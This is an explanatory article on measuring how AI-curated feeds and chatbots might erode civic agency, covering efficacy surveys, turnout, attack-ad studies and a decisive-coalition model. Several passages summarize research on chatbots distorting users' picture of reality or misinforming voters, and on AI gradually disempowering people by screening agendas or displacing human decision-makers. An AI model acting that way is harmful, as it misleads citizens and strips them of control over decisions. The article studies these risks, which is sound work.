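# Measuring the gradual loss of civic agency from AI-curated media

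## What a loss of civic agency is, and how it differs from a change of belief

Civic agency is a person's capacity and readiness to take part in politics and to have some influence on it. Citizens have a good deal of civic agency if they follow a local dispute, vote, write to a councilor and sometimes see a decision go differently as a result. Researchers have begun to ask whether AI-curated media could gradually reduce it. Such media include the feeds of social networks and video sites, where software called a recommender system selects and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. They also include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which some voters now use to research their ballots.

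Most studies of AI and politics measure opinions rather than civic agency. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes one of the largest, which used 91,000 conversations between chatbots and nearly 77,000 people in the UK to examine how such conversations change political attitudes. A study like this can show that people came to view a policy more favorably, but that change doesn't show whether they feel able to follow politics or will bother to vote next year.

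### Four parts of civic agency

Writers define civic agency differently. Fowler and Biekart, in their encyclopedia entry *Civic Agency*, define it as both a predisposition and a capability for living with others "with concern for the whole". They distinguish this capacity to pursue change from civic engagement, which is the process of pursuing it. Boyte, in *Building civic agency*, places the capacity in communities and groups that act together on common problems despite their disagreements. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, uses the term more narrowly for the capacity to speak, dissent, organize and seek justice, and classifies influence over collective decisions as "political agency". The broader meaning suits the question of gradual loss better, because people can remain fully free to speak while what they say has less influence.

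For purposes of measurement, civic agency has four parts: felt competence, the felt responsiveness of the political system, actual participation and actual influence.

Political scientists have studied the two feelings since the 1950s under the name of political efficacy. Internal efficacy is the belief that one is competent to understand politics and take part in it. External efficacy is the belief that government and politicians respond to people like oneself. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, ranks political efficacy with trust among the most relevant indicators of the state of a democracy. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991), in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, examined four new survey questions about internal efficacy and found that the answers reflected a single concept, distinct from external efficacy and from political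 trust.

Participation means voting above all, but also signing petitions, going to meetings and protesting. Influence is the effect of these actions on what governments decide. It is by far the hardest part to observe, because surveys record only whether citizens think they have it.

The parts of civic agency affect one another. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, an experiment with news stories, suggests that efficacy might motivate participation by making political action seem less burdensome and more worthwhile. Actions can also affect feelings. In the account that Fowler and Biekart draw from sociology, the results of acting, or of not acting, influence a person's later capabilities and choices. If that is right, a small discouragement could last longer than whatever caused it.

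### The same opinions with less agency

Ana, an invented voter, drives a bus in a mid-sized town. She wants a higher local tax to pay for evening buses, supports the party that promises it, votes in council elections and once spoke at a public hearing.

Suppose first that her feed fills with arguments about transport finance, in jargon she cannot follow, and she comes to feel that such matters are for cleverer people. Her felt competence has fallen, but she still wants the buses and the tax.

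Or suppose Ana understands the budget but watches clip after clip of councilors brushing residents aside, and concludes that nobody in the town hall listens. Her external efficacy has fallen. This case is harder to judge than it looks because her conclusion may be true. If the council does ignore residents, she has correctly learned that she had already lost influence, and a feed that kept her cheerful would not have helped her.

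Ana can stop participating without either feeling changing. Her feed carries no local news, so she misses the date of the election and doesn't vote, though she would gladly have done so. She can also lose influence while doing everything as before. She votes and writes her letter, but the council now receives ten thousand machine-written letters a month and has stopped reading any of them. In all of these cases, a pollster who asked Ana about the tax before and after would record no change in her opinion.

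A person can also change her beliefs without losing civic agency. Ana reads the budget, argues about it with a colleague, decides that the tax would fall hardest on tenants, and switches parties. Her opinion has reversed, but she is as confident, active and influential as before.

If she had switched because a chatbot gave her false figures, that would be a real harm, but a different one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one civic example, a person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on plans to clear it, and the comment misstates that person's position. The paper points out that the person is still capable of writing a faithful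 comment, so the concept concerns outcomes and not capacities. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs of such harm. The most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Privacy restrictions confined the team to single transcripts, so this result is poor evidence either way about a slow loss of civic agency.

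Experimental evidence also separates opinion from action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. The versions of the chatbot that shifted opinion most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, although with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could have missed a moderate link. A more telling, though exploratory, result is that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. A chatbot can evidently change what people do about a view they already hold. In these experiments it made them more likely to act, but in principle it could also make them less likely to.

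### How AI systems might discourage people

A recommender system largely determines how much politics its users see and in what tone, even when nobody intends the result. If few people click on council news, a system optimized for clicks will show little of it. If angry posts hold attention, most of the politics users see will be angry, and some users will turn away from politics altogether.

Chatbots raise a different worry because people ask them for advice. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates before the US midterm elections of November 2026. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in the same report. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT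 to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were asking AI whom to vote for. These voters still turn out, but they may lose practice in judging for themselves. Giovanola suggests that over time this kind of reliance could weaken citizens' confidence in their ability to form beliefs.

It is debatable whether losing practice at a skill means losing agency. Sharma and colleagues compare it with giving up celestial navigation for GPS, which people can do without being any less in command of their lives. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by their own values or acting on those values. Political judgment seems more likely to meet that condition than celestial navigation, though looking up what a ballot measure does may not. Users' satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether they are being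 disempowered, because in feedback data from Claude, conversations the team flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline.

The concern is an effect that builds up over months or years of exposure to feeds and chatbots. A single evening with one presumably does very little, and the effect may still be too small to see after a few weeks.

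*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a far broader argument about gradual loss. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labor and thought. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more of that work, the government depends less on its citizens and loses much of its incentive to heed their votes. The paper cites "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their people. Losses in one system then spread to the others. For example, firms that profit from AI can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, which brings them more profit. None of this requires an AI system to seek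 power. Elections might continue while voters lose control over the decisions that matter, perhaps permanently, an outcome the paper regards as an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about whole societies. They call for indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, but they present no data on whether particular citizens feel or act differently. Of the four parts, their argument mainly concerns influence. Ana could vote in every election, sure of her grasp of the issues, and still lose her influence. An experiment on whether a feed harms its users would therefore neither refute nor confirm their argument, whatever it found. They use historical reasoning to support their starting premise that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and a reader who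 doubts that premise will see less to lose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

### How the same systems might draw people in

The case for the opposite effect is about as good, and some trials support it. Following politics takes time, and official language puts people off. A tool that explains a ballot measure in two minutes and answers follow-up questions could make people feel more competent and make voting less of a chore. A recommender system could show a polling date to someone who would never have looked for it. Giovanola lists many risks but sees risks and opportunities as coming from the same capabilities, with the outcome depending on how people design, deploy and govern them.

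Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025), in *BallotBot*, tested a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide for California's referendums of November 2024. Voters who used the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and engaged more with political information than those who used the ordinary digital guide, and less-informed voters found information easier to get. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on self-reported turnout. The chatbot also reduced overconfidence, so a fall in felt competence need not be damage. A voter who discovers how complicated a ballot measure is may feel less competent while becoming more competent.

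Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used an AI guide built on nonpartisan data reported a greater intention to vote than people who consulted their own preferred sources, and their policy preferences matched their chosen candidates more closely. Intending to vote is easier than voting, so these reports are weaker evidence than turnout records would be. General-purpose chatbots may also inform people. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had people research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups.

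Everyday use of AI also looks more like help with errands than indoctrination. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. These collections are not representative of users, let alone citizens. Zu notes that people might otherwise have taken such requests to a search engine, an agency's website, another person or nowhere at all. The effect on civic agency depends heavily on how common each alternative is. A complaint to the council that nobody would otherwise have written is a gain in participation. If Ana would otherwise have asked a neighbor who goes to council meetings, she gets her letter written but misses a conversation that might have led her to attend the next meeting.

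### How to read an experimental result

Comparing heavy and light users of a feed cannot settle any of this, because the two groups also differ in age, interests and much else. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives a treatment. In a large study, the groups then start out alike on average, so a later gap beyond what chance would produce must come from the treatment. This establishes the effect of being assigned to the treatment. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes this point for chatbots. Researchers can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot, but the content of the conversations isn't random because people steer them differently.

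Effects on yes-or-no outcomes are measured in percentage points. A fall in turnout from 60% to 57% is a fall of three points, or 5% of its former level, which sounds worse. In the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot raised petition signing by 19.7 points over a neutral conversation.

Steps on a seven-point scale and a hundred-point scale aren't directly comparable, so researchers usually report changes in scale answers in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the same experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, an increase of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it.

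Every such figure is an estimate, and a different sample of participants would have given a slightly different one. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true effect. Loosely, the interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well. When researchers report "no effect found", they usually mean that the interval includes zero.

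"No clear effect" can mean very different things. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people use a new feed, 1,000 keep the old one, and 60% of each group votes. The estimated effect is zero, but the interval runs from a fall of about 4.3 points to a rise of the same size. The feed could be keeping one voter in 25 at home without the trial showing it. With 100,000 people in each group and the same turnout, the interval shrinks to about 0.4 points on either side, and the researchers can rule out a larger fall over the period they studied. So when Ash and colleagues report no clear effect on turnout, the width of the interval matters as much as the finding. Even the trial with 200,000 people could easily miss a feed that lowered turnout by a fifth of a point in its first month and continued to lower it afterward.

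## How civic agency is measured

The oldest measures of civic agency are survey questions about efficacy. In 1952 Angus Campbell and colleagues at the University of Michigan put several of them into a national survey that later became the American National Election Studies (ANES). In *The Voter Decides* (1954), Campbell, Gurin and Miller treated efficacy as a single feeling that one person's political acts can make a difference, so civic duties are worth the trouble. According to Arzheimer's encyclopedia entry *Political Efficacy* (2008), the team had no grand theory behind the questions and simply considered them interesting and relevant to the politics of the day.

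Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements:

- Public officials don't care much what people like me think.
- People like me have no say in what the government does.
- Voting is the only way people like me can have a say.
- Politics can seem too complicated for a person like me to understand.

Agreement always counted as low efficacy. A polite respondent who agreed with whatever the interviewer read out would therefore have looked thoroughly discouraged.

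### Two kinds of efficacy

In 1959 Robert Lane pointed out that the statements mixed two beliefs, and 15 years later George Balch confirmed it statistically. The first two statements concern the political system (external efficacy), while the last two concern one's own abilities (internal efficacy). The statements never fit these two categories very well. For example, someone who calls voting their only way to have a say could just as well be describing the system as themselves.

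Such ambiguity can reverse a finding. A 1968 survey found higher internal efficacy among white Americans than among Black Americans, and a 1967 survey found the opposite. Shingles (1987), in *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, traces the conflict to the 1968 questions, which measured external efficacy instead.

ANES tested replacement questions in 1987. In *1987 Pilot Study*, Craig, Niemi and Shingles (1988) recommended internal efficacy questions about, for example, feeling well qualified to take part in politics and feeling able to do as good a job in office as most people. They also wanted some questions worded in the opposite direction to offset respondents' habit of agreeing. For external efficacy, they tried to separate faith in the system, such as the belief that citizens have many legal ways to influence government, from faith in the politicians in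 office. Shingles thought the data supported this split, but Craig and Niemi thought too many people had agreed with everything for anyone to be sure. Craig, Niemi and Silver (1990) later reported on the pilot questions in *Political efficacy and trust*.

The distinction matters for slow effects because, as Shingles argues, attitudes to the political system are probably more stable than attitudes to officeholders, which an election can change overnight.

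External efficacy is easy to confuse with trust, too. People who trust the government expect it to do the right thing whether or not anyone takes part, while people with high external efficacy expect taking part to work. Shingles cites earlier studies in which distrust, combined with high internal efficacy, encouraged people to act. A feed that made its users more cynical could therefore lead some of them to vote. Researchers who study attack ads often ask about efficacy as well as turnout.

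ANES adopted four new internal items in 1988. Respondents choose among five answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and the total score runs from 0 to 16, according to EMERGE, a catalog of empowerment measures. An experiment by Niemi and colleagues suggested that the order of the questions did not affect the answers.

### Reliability and stability

A more recent instrument, the Political Efficacy Short Scale, has four items, each answered on a five-point scale. In two of them, respondents say whether they are good at understanding political issues and confident enough to join a political discussion. In the other two, they say whether politicians try to stay in touch with the people and care what ordinary people think. The German research institute GESIS publishes the items in English.

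The scale's reliability is good for its short length. McDonald's omega, a common measure of reliability, estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from what the items have in common rather than from noise, so 1 means no noise. Omega was between 0.84 and 0.88 for both kinds of efficacy in online samples of 468 people in the UK and 474 in Germany. Beierlein, Kemper and colleagues report in *PEKS* that the German original had lower values for external efficacy, from 0.69 to 0.72.

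Just over 110 people in each country answered again three to four weeks later. Their internal efficacy scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.83 in the UK and 0.87 in Germany, and their external efficacy scores at 0.68 and 0.75. External efficacy may be less stable because it responds more to political events.

These correlations give a rough idea of how small an effect a study could detect. If the spread of scores stays the same, the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two rounds. For external efficacy in the UK that is √(2 × 0.32), or 0.8 SD. One person's score can evidently change a lot in a month for no particular reason, but averages are far steadier. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average change would be about ±0.07 SD for external efficacy and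 ±0.05 SD for internal efficacy. If a feed lowered external efficacy by 0.02 SD a month, the effect would be too small to detect in the first month, but if the losses kept adding up it would be fairly clear after a year.

People inclined to present themselves favorably scored higher on both kinds of efficacy in the UK and on internal efficacy in Germany. This tendency could bias experiments, because a treatment that made people want to look more competent could raise their scores without making them feel more competent.

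### Comparing groups and years

People can interpret the questions on a reliable scale differently, so researchers test for measurement invariance. To compare average efficacy across countries or years, they need a strict form of invariance, in which people with the same underlying sense of efficacy give the same answers on average, regardless of country or year. A weaker form lets researchers compare how efficacy relates to other things, such as voting, but not its average level.

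The short scale passed the stricter test between the UK and Germany, but in *State responsiveness, collective efficacy and threat perception*, which covers eight countries, the questions about whether the state responds to citizens passed only the weaker test. *Measurement Invariance of Political Efficacy*, a master's thesis on three rounds of the European Social Survey, found that researchers could compare averages over time in every country except Austria and Poland.

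The longest series comes from the United States. Average external efficacy there fell from about 65 out of 100 in 1952 to roughly 45 in 2000 and 22 in 2024, according to the radio station WIBC's report on an analysis by Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), *Public opinion trends in American society*. Nearly half of that fall came before 2000, and so before social media feeds. The yearly decline more than doubled after 2000, but a national trend cannot separate the effect of feeds from the effects of everything else that changed. In the 1970s, scholars blamed television for an earlier part of the same decline, and Arzheimer describes that dispute as far from settled.

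The survey also changed. According to *Public Offices Don't Care*, which documents one of the items, respondents could answer "neither agree nor disagree" only from 1988 on. In the 1990s the wording went from "I don't think public officials care much" to a flat statement that they don't. ANES handled a 2008 change to the "too complicated" question better, keeping the old version in use alongside the new one until 2012 so that analysts can estimate how much difference the wording makes.

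Fewer people now agree to take part, too. The response rate for face-to-face ANES interviews fell from 61% in 2000 to 33% in 2024. If people who feel powerless are the most likely to refuse, the surveys understate the decline in how much power people feel they have. Cheaper online panels face the newer problem of AI bots posing as respondents. Druckman and colleagues cite a test in which a fairly basic bot passed nearly all the usual checks for fake respondents and altered the results.

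### Feeling capable without having influence

Even a perfect efficacy scale would measure only what people believe about their influence, and that belief can rise while their influence falls. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank, warns that losing agency to AI might feel like convenience or relief. Boudreaux also reports gaining agency from AI, which has made it possible to build apps and simulations that once seemed out of reach. The gain may be real, but one would expect Boudreaux to feel more capable even if it were not.

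A Dutch survey suggests how a feed might produce such a feeling. In *Feeling Informed and Feeling Heard*, Wan, Araujo and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,930 people about their use of recommender systems on seven platforms. Frequent users reported higher internal and external efficacy. The link with internal efficacy was mediated by how much political information people thought they encountered, and the link with external efficacy by how closely they thought the content matched their own opinions. These findings count against the worry that recommender systems put users off politics altogether. The study also divided respondents into those who avoided recommender systems and those who used them for news, for trends or for brands. These groups differed in internal efficacy even after controlling for which platforms they used.

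The result for external efficacy is more troubling. Suppose Ana, the invented bus driver, opens an app and sees many posts demanding evening buses. She may conclude that people like her have a voice, although the council has read none of the posts. She would then answer more positively when asked whether politicians care, even though she still had no influence. She might also be right, since a council facing an election has good reason to notice a popular demand. The survey cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not measure what officials did.

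A single survey also cannot establish that using recommender systems raised anyone's efficacy. When researchers write that one thing affects another "via" a third, they have usually multiplied two associations. Here the first would be between using recommender systems and seeing political information, and the second between seeing that information and feeling competent, with use held constant. If the two were 0.3 and 0.4, the indirect path would be 0.12. This calculation cannot show which variable causes which. *Adaptation of the internal political efficacy scale and its associations with empathy*, a Turkish study that used a similar method, warns readers to treat such paths as associations, not causal effects.

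Interest in politics alone could produce the whole Dutch pattern. Interested people may use feeds more, notice more politics in them and feel more competent regardless of what they see there. In the tests by Beierlein and colleagues, internal efficacy correlated at 0.69 with political interest, a very strong association for survey data. The Dutch respondents also reported their own exposure, and confident people may remember seeing more politics even if they didn't see more.

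Wan's later work suggests that efficacy may affect what people do with a feed. *How Political Efficacy Relates to Algorithmic Selection* (Bruns, 2026), a conference report, describes how Wan combined a survey with about 190 users' records from Google Discover, a news feed selected entirely by software. Only 8.7% of some 70,000 visited links were political, and 66 users never opened a political link. People with higher efficacy of either kind were more likely to click on political links. Over time, users with high internal efficacy drew on a wider range of sources, and users with low internal efficacy drew on a narrower one. If that gap is real, an average across all users could stay flat despite a decline among the least confident. The records don't show what causes what, but the project's plan, described in ASCoR's *The effects of algorithmic gatekeeping on individuals political efficacy*,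 includes a final phase that tests different recommender system designs. Surveying the same people repeatedly would also help, though it requires its own statistical models.

### Measuring what people do

People's feelings about politics can differ from their political behavior. Druckman and colleagues note that American men and women differ in how confident they are that they understand politics, but not in how often they vote. Researchers therefore need to record behavior as well as feelings.

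Asking people whether they voted is cheap, but some nonvoters claim that they did. ANES's *Pilot Study Reports* list a 1987 experiment on making self-reported turnout more accurate and a 1989 experiment on vote validation. Validated turnout avoids faulty memories and lies because researchers look participants up in official records, but they can still fail to find someone who has moved or pick the wrong person with the same name. Each election also yields only one yes or no per person, and someone might keep voting from a sense of duty for years after they stopped believing that it mattered.

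Donations vary in amount and can happen at any time, so they could show a change between elections. But most people never give, public records often omit small gifts, and a donor may stop because they lost a job rather than because they became discouraged.

Hackenburg and colleagues found their large effect on petition signing within a single conversation, which makes signatures a sensitive measure for an experiment. But because signing takes only seconds, a person could sign ten petitions a month while dropping every civic activity that takes an evening.

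Writing to an official used to take enough effort that a letter was decent evidence of commitment. A chatbot can now write one in moments, so an increase in letters may not mean that people are more committed. Researchers could count replies and changed decisions instead, but that data is much harder to collect.

Protest has the opposite problem. It takes a lot of effort and few people do it, so an ordinary survey sample may contain too few protesters to detect a change. A rise in protest could mean that citizens have become bolder or that the usual political channels have stopped working, so it isn't necessarily a good sign for civic agency. Several studies link willingness to protest with high internal but low external efficacy, meaning that people feel capable but ignored.

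### Measuring who can decide

To study influence itself, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Their model is based on decisive coalitions. A coalition is usually called decisive for a choice between two options if, whenever all its members prefer one option, that option wins regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive.

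Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe how AI can reduce human agency by replacing people in decisions, gaining decision-making power alongside them, or controlling which options reach them.

A small invented example shows how the metrics work. Five councilors decide by majority vote whether to adopt each bus plan. Any three can pass a plan, so there are ten minimal coalitions, each with three human members.

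Suppose first that the council automates two councilors' work and abolishes their seats. Any two of the remaining three can now carry a plan, so the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, each with two members. Fewer people hold the power, but they are all still human.

If the council instead gives those two votes to AI systems, there are again ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human. Six contain two councilors and one AI system, and three contain one councilor and both AI systems. An analyst who counted the coalitions and measured their size would find no difference from the original council, because only their composition has changed.

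Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose all five councilors keep their votes, but an AI system screens the proposals and passes on only a few. An analyst who looks only at the vote will find no change. If the analyst includes the screening, adopting a plan takes three councilors plus the AI system, so each of the ten minimal coalitions has four members, including the AI system. Minimal coalitions have grown while people have lost power, so coalition size alone is a poor measure of people's power. The AI system can also block any plan by itself, and the councilors may never learn that the plan existed. A feed can do something similar to Ana if it never shows her a proposal, though she has other ways to hear of it.

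In the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system that settled everything alone would fit this description. On the usual definition, so would five councilors who could act only by unanimous agreement, since their sole minimal coalition would be all five of them. The metrics have to be read together to distinguish such cases.

This calculation measures power over decisions, using the voting rule and the list of who can vote, screen or veto. It does not include people's confidence, so Ana could feel more capable than ever while the coalitions that include her disappeared. The model would also not detect the effect of a feed that discouraged her from voting, because her legal power to join a majority would not change. It can therefore supplement efficacy scales and turnout records but not replace them.

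Applying it to a real government would be difficult, since formal rules often differ from practice. Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler signs over time, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system handles. These signs also need careful interpretation, because people will rarely override a system that is usually right. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

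### The measures compared

The speeds in this table are rough judgments, not measured rates.

| Measure | What it captures | How fast it could move | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal efficacy scale | Felt competence in politics | Weeks in an experiment, probably years in ordinary life | Confidence can differ from competence |
| External efficacy scale | Felt responsiveness of government | Days, after an election or scandal | Political events, and beliefs that don't match actual influence |
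| Self-reported voting | Claimed participation in an election | One election to the next | Nonvoters who say they voted |
| Validated turnout | Recorded participation in an election | One election to the next, slower where voting is a habit | Failed or false matches with official records |
| Donations | Willingness to spend money on politics | Days to months | Income, and small gifts missing from public records |
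| Petition signing | Readiness to take an easy action | Minutes | Signatures that reflect little commitment |
| Contacting officials | Attempts to influence a decision | Days to months | Machine-written messages that inflate the count |
| Protest | Readiness to take a costly action | Days, usually after a particular event | Few participants, and rises that may reflect lost influence |
| Decisive coalitions | Power over decisions | Overnight if rules change, years if practice drifts | Leaving out informal power, such as control of the agenda |

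## Attack advertising and turnout: experiments, election data and meta-analyses

Attack ads, in which a candidate criticizes an opponent instead of promoting their own record, are the oldest test case for the idea that media can make people less active as citizens. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have argued over whether such ads cause demobilization, a fall in political participation, especially voting, that results from what people have seen or heard. Journalists have mostly assumed that they do. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) cites a count of 186 newspaper and magazine articles that linked negative ads with turnout between 2000 and 2005. In 65% of them the writer concluded that the ads depress turnout, and in 6% that they might raise it.

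### The experiments that started the dispute

Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994), in *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, showed people a local news program with either a positive or a negative ad for a real candidate in the regular commercial break. The team kept the pictures and sound the same and varied only the tone, so slicker production or a more likable voice could not explain a difference between the groups. Viewers of the negative ad were about five percentage points less likely to say they would vote. They also became more cynical about whether officials and elections respond to the public.

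The experiments eventually included 2,216 residents of Southern California. Lau and colleagues calculated that the negative ads lowered internal efficacy by 0.10 SD and external efficacy by 0.14 SD. Those are large effects for one ad, but the experimenters measured them just after the program and asked only whether people intended to vote. The participants were also volunteers from one region, not a random sample of voters.

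The team then tested whether the effect appeared in real elections, using the 34 US Senate races of 1992. They classified a race as negative if both candidates relied heavily on attacks, positive if both largely avoided them, and mixed otherwise (Ansolabehere and Iyengar, 1996). Turnout averaged 57% of the voting-age population in positive races, 52.4% in mixed races and 49.7% in negative ones. After the team adjusted for other factors, the gap between positive and negative races was 4.5 points, close to the experimental result. Rolloff, in which people vote for president but skip the Senate race on the same ballot, was 3.3% in positive races and 6% in negative ones.

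Close races tended to be the most negative, but closeness usually raises turnout, so it cannot easily explain the lower turnout in negative races. A bigger problem is that the comparison was largely between small states and big ones, which differ in many ways besides their ads. The 12 states with positive campaigns, among them Vermont, Idaho and both Dakotas, held only 13% of the country's voting-age population, while California, New York and Pennsylvania all had negative campaigns.

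### Wattenberg and Brians's challenge

*Negative Campaign Advertising* (Wattenberg and Brians, 1996), a draft of an article published three years later, tested the claim with the 1992 ANES survey. Interviewers asked people whether they remembered any presidential campaign ads on television and what they remembered. Of those who complained about too much negative advertising, 82% said they had voted, compared with 76% of those who did not complain. Among people who recalled a particular attack ad, the figure was 84%. The difference was especially large in groups that seldom vote. People without a high school degree were 16 points more likely to report voting if they had something to say about negative ads.

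People who recalled negative ads also had higher efficacy, the reverse of the experimental finding. Wattenberg and Brians suggest that an attack on an issue voters care about might show them that politicians are at least trying to address their concerns.

People who follow politics are more likely both to remember ads and to vote, which could explain the link between recall and voting. When Wattenberg and Brians controlled for education, interest in the campaign and news habits, the link remained but was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Such controls rarely capture all the differences in how closely people follow politics.

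Wattenberg and Brians's criticism of the Senate data was more damaging. They doubted from the start that the tone of one race could change turnout much when the ballot also included a presidential contest and many others. When they could not reproduce the published figures from official returns, they asked for the dataset and found errors in it. For Ohio, which had a negative race, the dataset showed rolloff of 9.4%, but the official returns gave 2.8%, apparently because the team had left out votes for minor candidates. The same mistake raised the figure for Kansas, which had a positive race, from 2.7% to 8.1%, so the errors did not all favor the theory, although Wattenberg and Brians thought most did. The dataset also excluded absentee ballots, on the reasoning that these voters had decided before the final barrage of ads, but neither the article nor the later book mentioned this. In California,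 17% of voters had cast absentee ballots.

In the complete returns, rolloff was about the same in positive and negative races. Turnout was still higher in positive races, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Wattenberg and Brians controlled for Southern states and for states with election-day registration or no registration (p > 0.15). Two such states, North Dakota (no registration) and Wisconsin (election-day registration), had positive campaigns. With 34 races, though, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that tone has no effect.

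The published version is milder than the draft. In *Negative Campaign Advertising*, Wattenberg and Brians (1999) call the Senate analysis "deeply flawed" instead of "hopelessly flawed". They conclude from the survey only that people who recalled negative ads were no less likely to vote, whereas the draft had argued that the ads helped mobilize people.

### The original team's reply

In a reply in the same issue of the journal, *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon (1999) argued that recall is a poor measure of exposure. People forget most of the ads they see, and people who already plan to vote may pay more attention to ads, in which case the intention to vote affects recall and not the other way round.

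They tried to get around this problem with instrumental variables. This method requires an outside factor that changes how many ads people see but doesn't otherwise affect whether they vote. Suppose campaigns bought far more airtime in one city than in a similar city because a station there happened to have it available. Researchers could then use only the difference in exposure that the airtime produced, and ignore differences due to people's own interest in politics. With this method, they found in the ANES data that negative ads lowered turnout. A new analysis of the Senate races gave the same result. The method's weakness is that data can seldom confirm that the outside factor affects turnout only through ad exposure.

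FORRT's *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this reply by three of the four original researchers as the only successful replication of the 1994 study. Other researchers have found mixed results in Senate races. Lau and colleagues summarize a 2006 reanalysis by Deborah Brooks in which 1992 turnout was one to three points higher where campaigns were more positive, depending on how the model was set up. They also summarize a study of 33 contested Senate primaries in 1998, in which turnout was higher where campaigns were more negative. Thirty-odd races are probably too few to separate the effect of tone from everything else that varies between states.

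### Why attacks might keep voters home or bring them out

Ansolabehere and Iyengar give three reasons why attacks might discourage voters. Supporters of the attacked candidate may lose enthusiasm and stay home, which is easier than switching sides. People may come to dislike both candidates. Or repeated attacks may weaken the feeling that voting is a duty and that elections are legitimate. The difference matters for civic agency because a voter who dislikes this year's candidates may return at the next election, while better candidates may not bring back someone who has stopped believing in elections.

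Ansolabehere and Iyengar also believed that campaigns use attacks deliberately to shrink the electorate. Wattenberg and Brians countered that if 53 million people plan to vote for the Democrat and 47 million for the Republican, the Republican would have to keep more than six million Democrats at home to win, but convert only a little over three million. Since most voters vote out of habit, converting them looks easier. This is a reason to doubt that campaigns usually try to keep voters home, though they could still do so by accident.

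There are as many reasons to expect attacks to raise turnout as to lower it. *Negative campaigning and electoral mobilization* (Maier, Stier and Dian, 2025) collects the main ones. Negative messages may contain more information than positive ones, and informed people vote more. People tend to work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, so a warning about a candidate may motivate them more than a promise. Attacks can arouse emotions such as fear that lead people to look for information. And because politicians who attack each other break the ordinary rule of politeness, voters may infer that the election matters.

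The evidence for the informational route is weak. Lau and colleagues pooled the available studies and found that negative ads were moderately easier to remember than positive ones, by 0.35 SD. But negative ads raised knowledge of the campaign by only 0.07 SD and did not raise interest in it.

### Attempts to reconcile the findings

If attack ads discourage some people from voting and motivate others to vote, the two effects could largely cancel out and leave an average near zero. Several researchers have tried to work out who responds in which way, and when.

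Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argues that an attack lowers turnout only when people see it after they have chosen a candidate, and only if it targets that candidate. Suppose Ana, the invented bus driver, hasn't decided between two candidates for mayor. An attack on one of them helps her choose, which makes her more likely to vote. If she sees the same ad a week after choosing the candidate it attacks, she has a reason to doubt her choice but little time or inclination to make another, and she may stay home. In *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout* (2014), Krupnikov used a single dataset to show that exposure to negative ads mobilized people at one point in a campaign and demobilized them at others.

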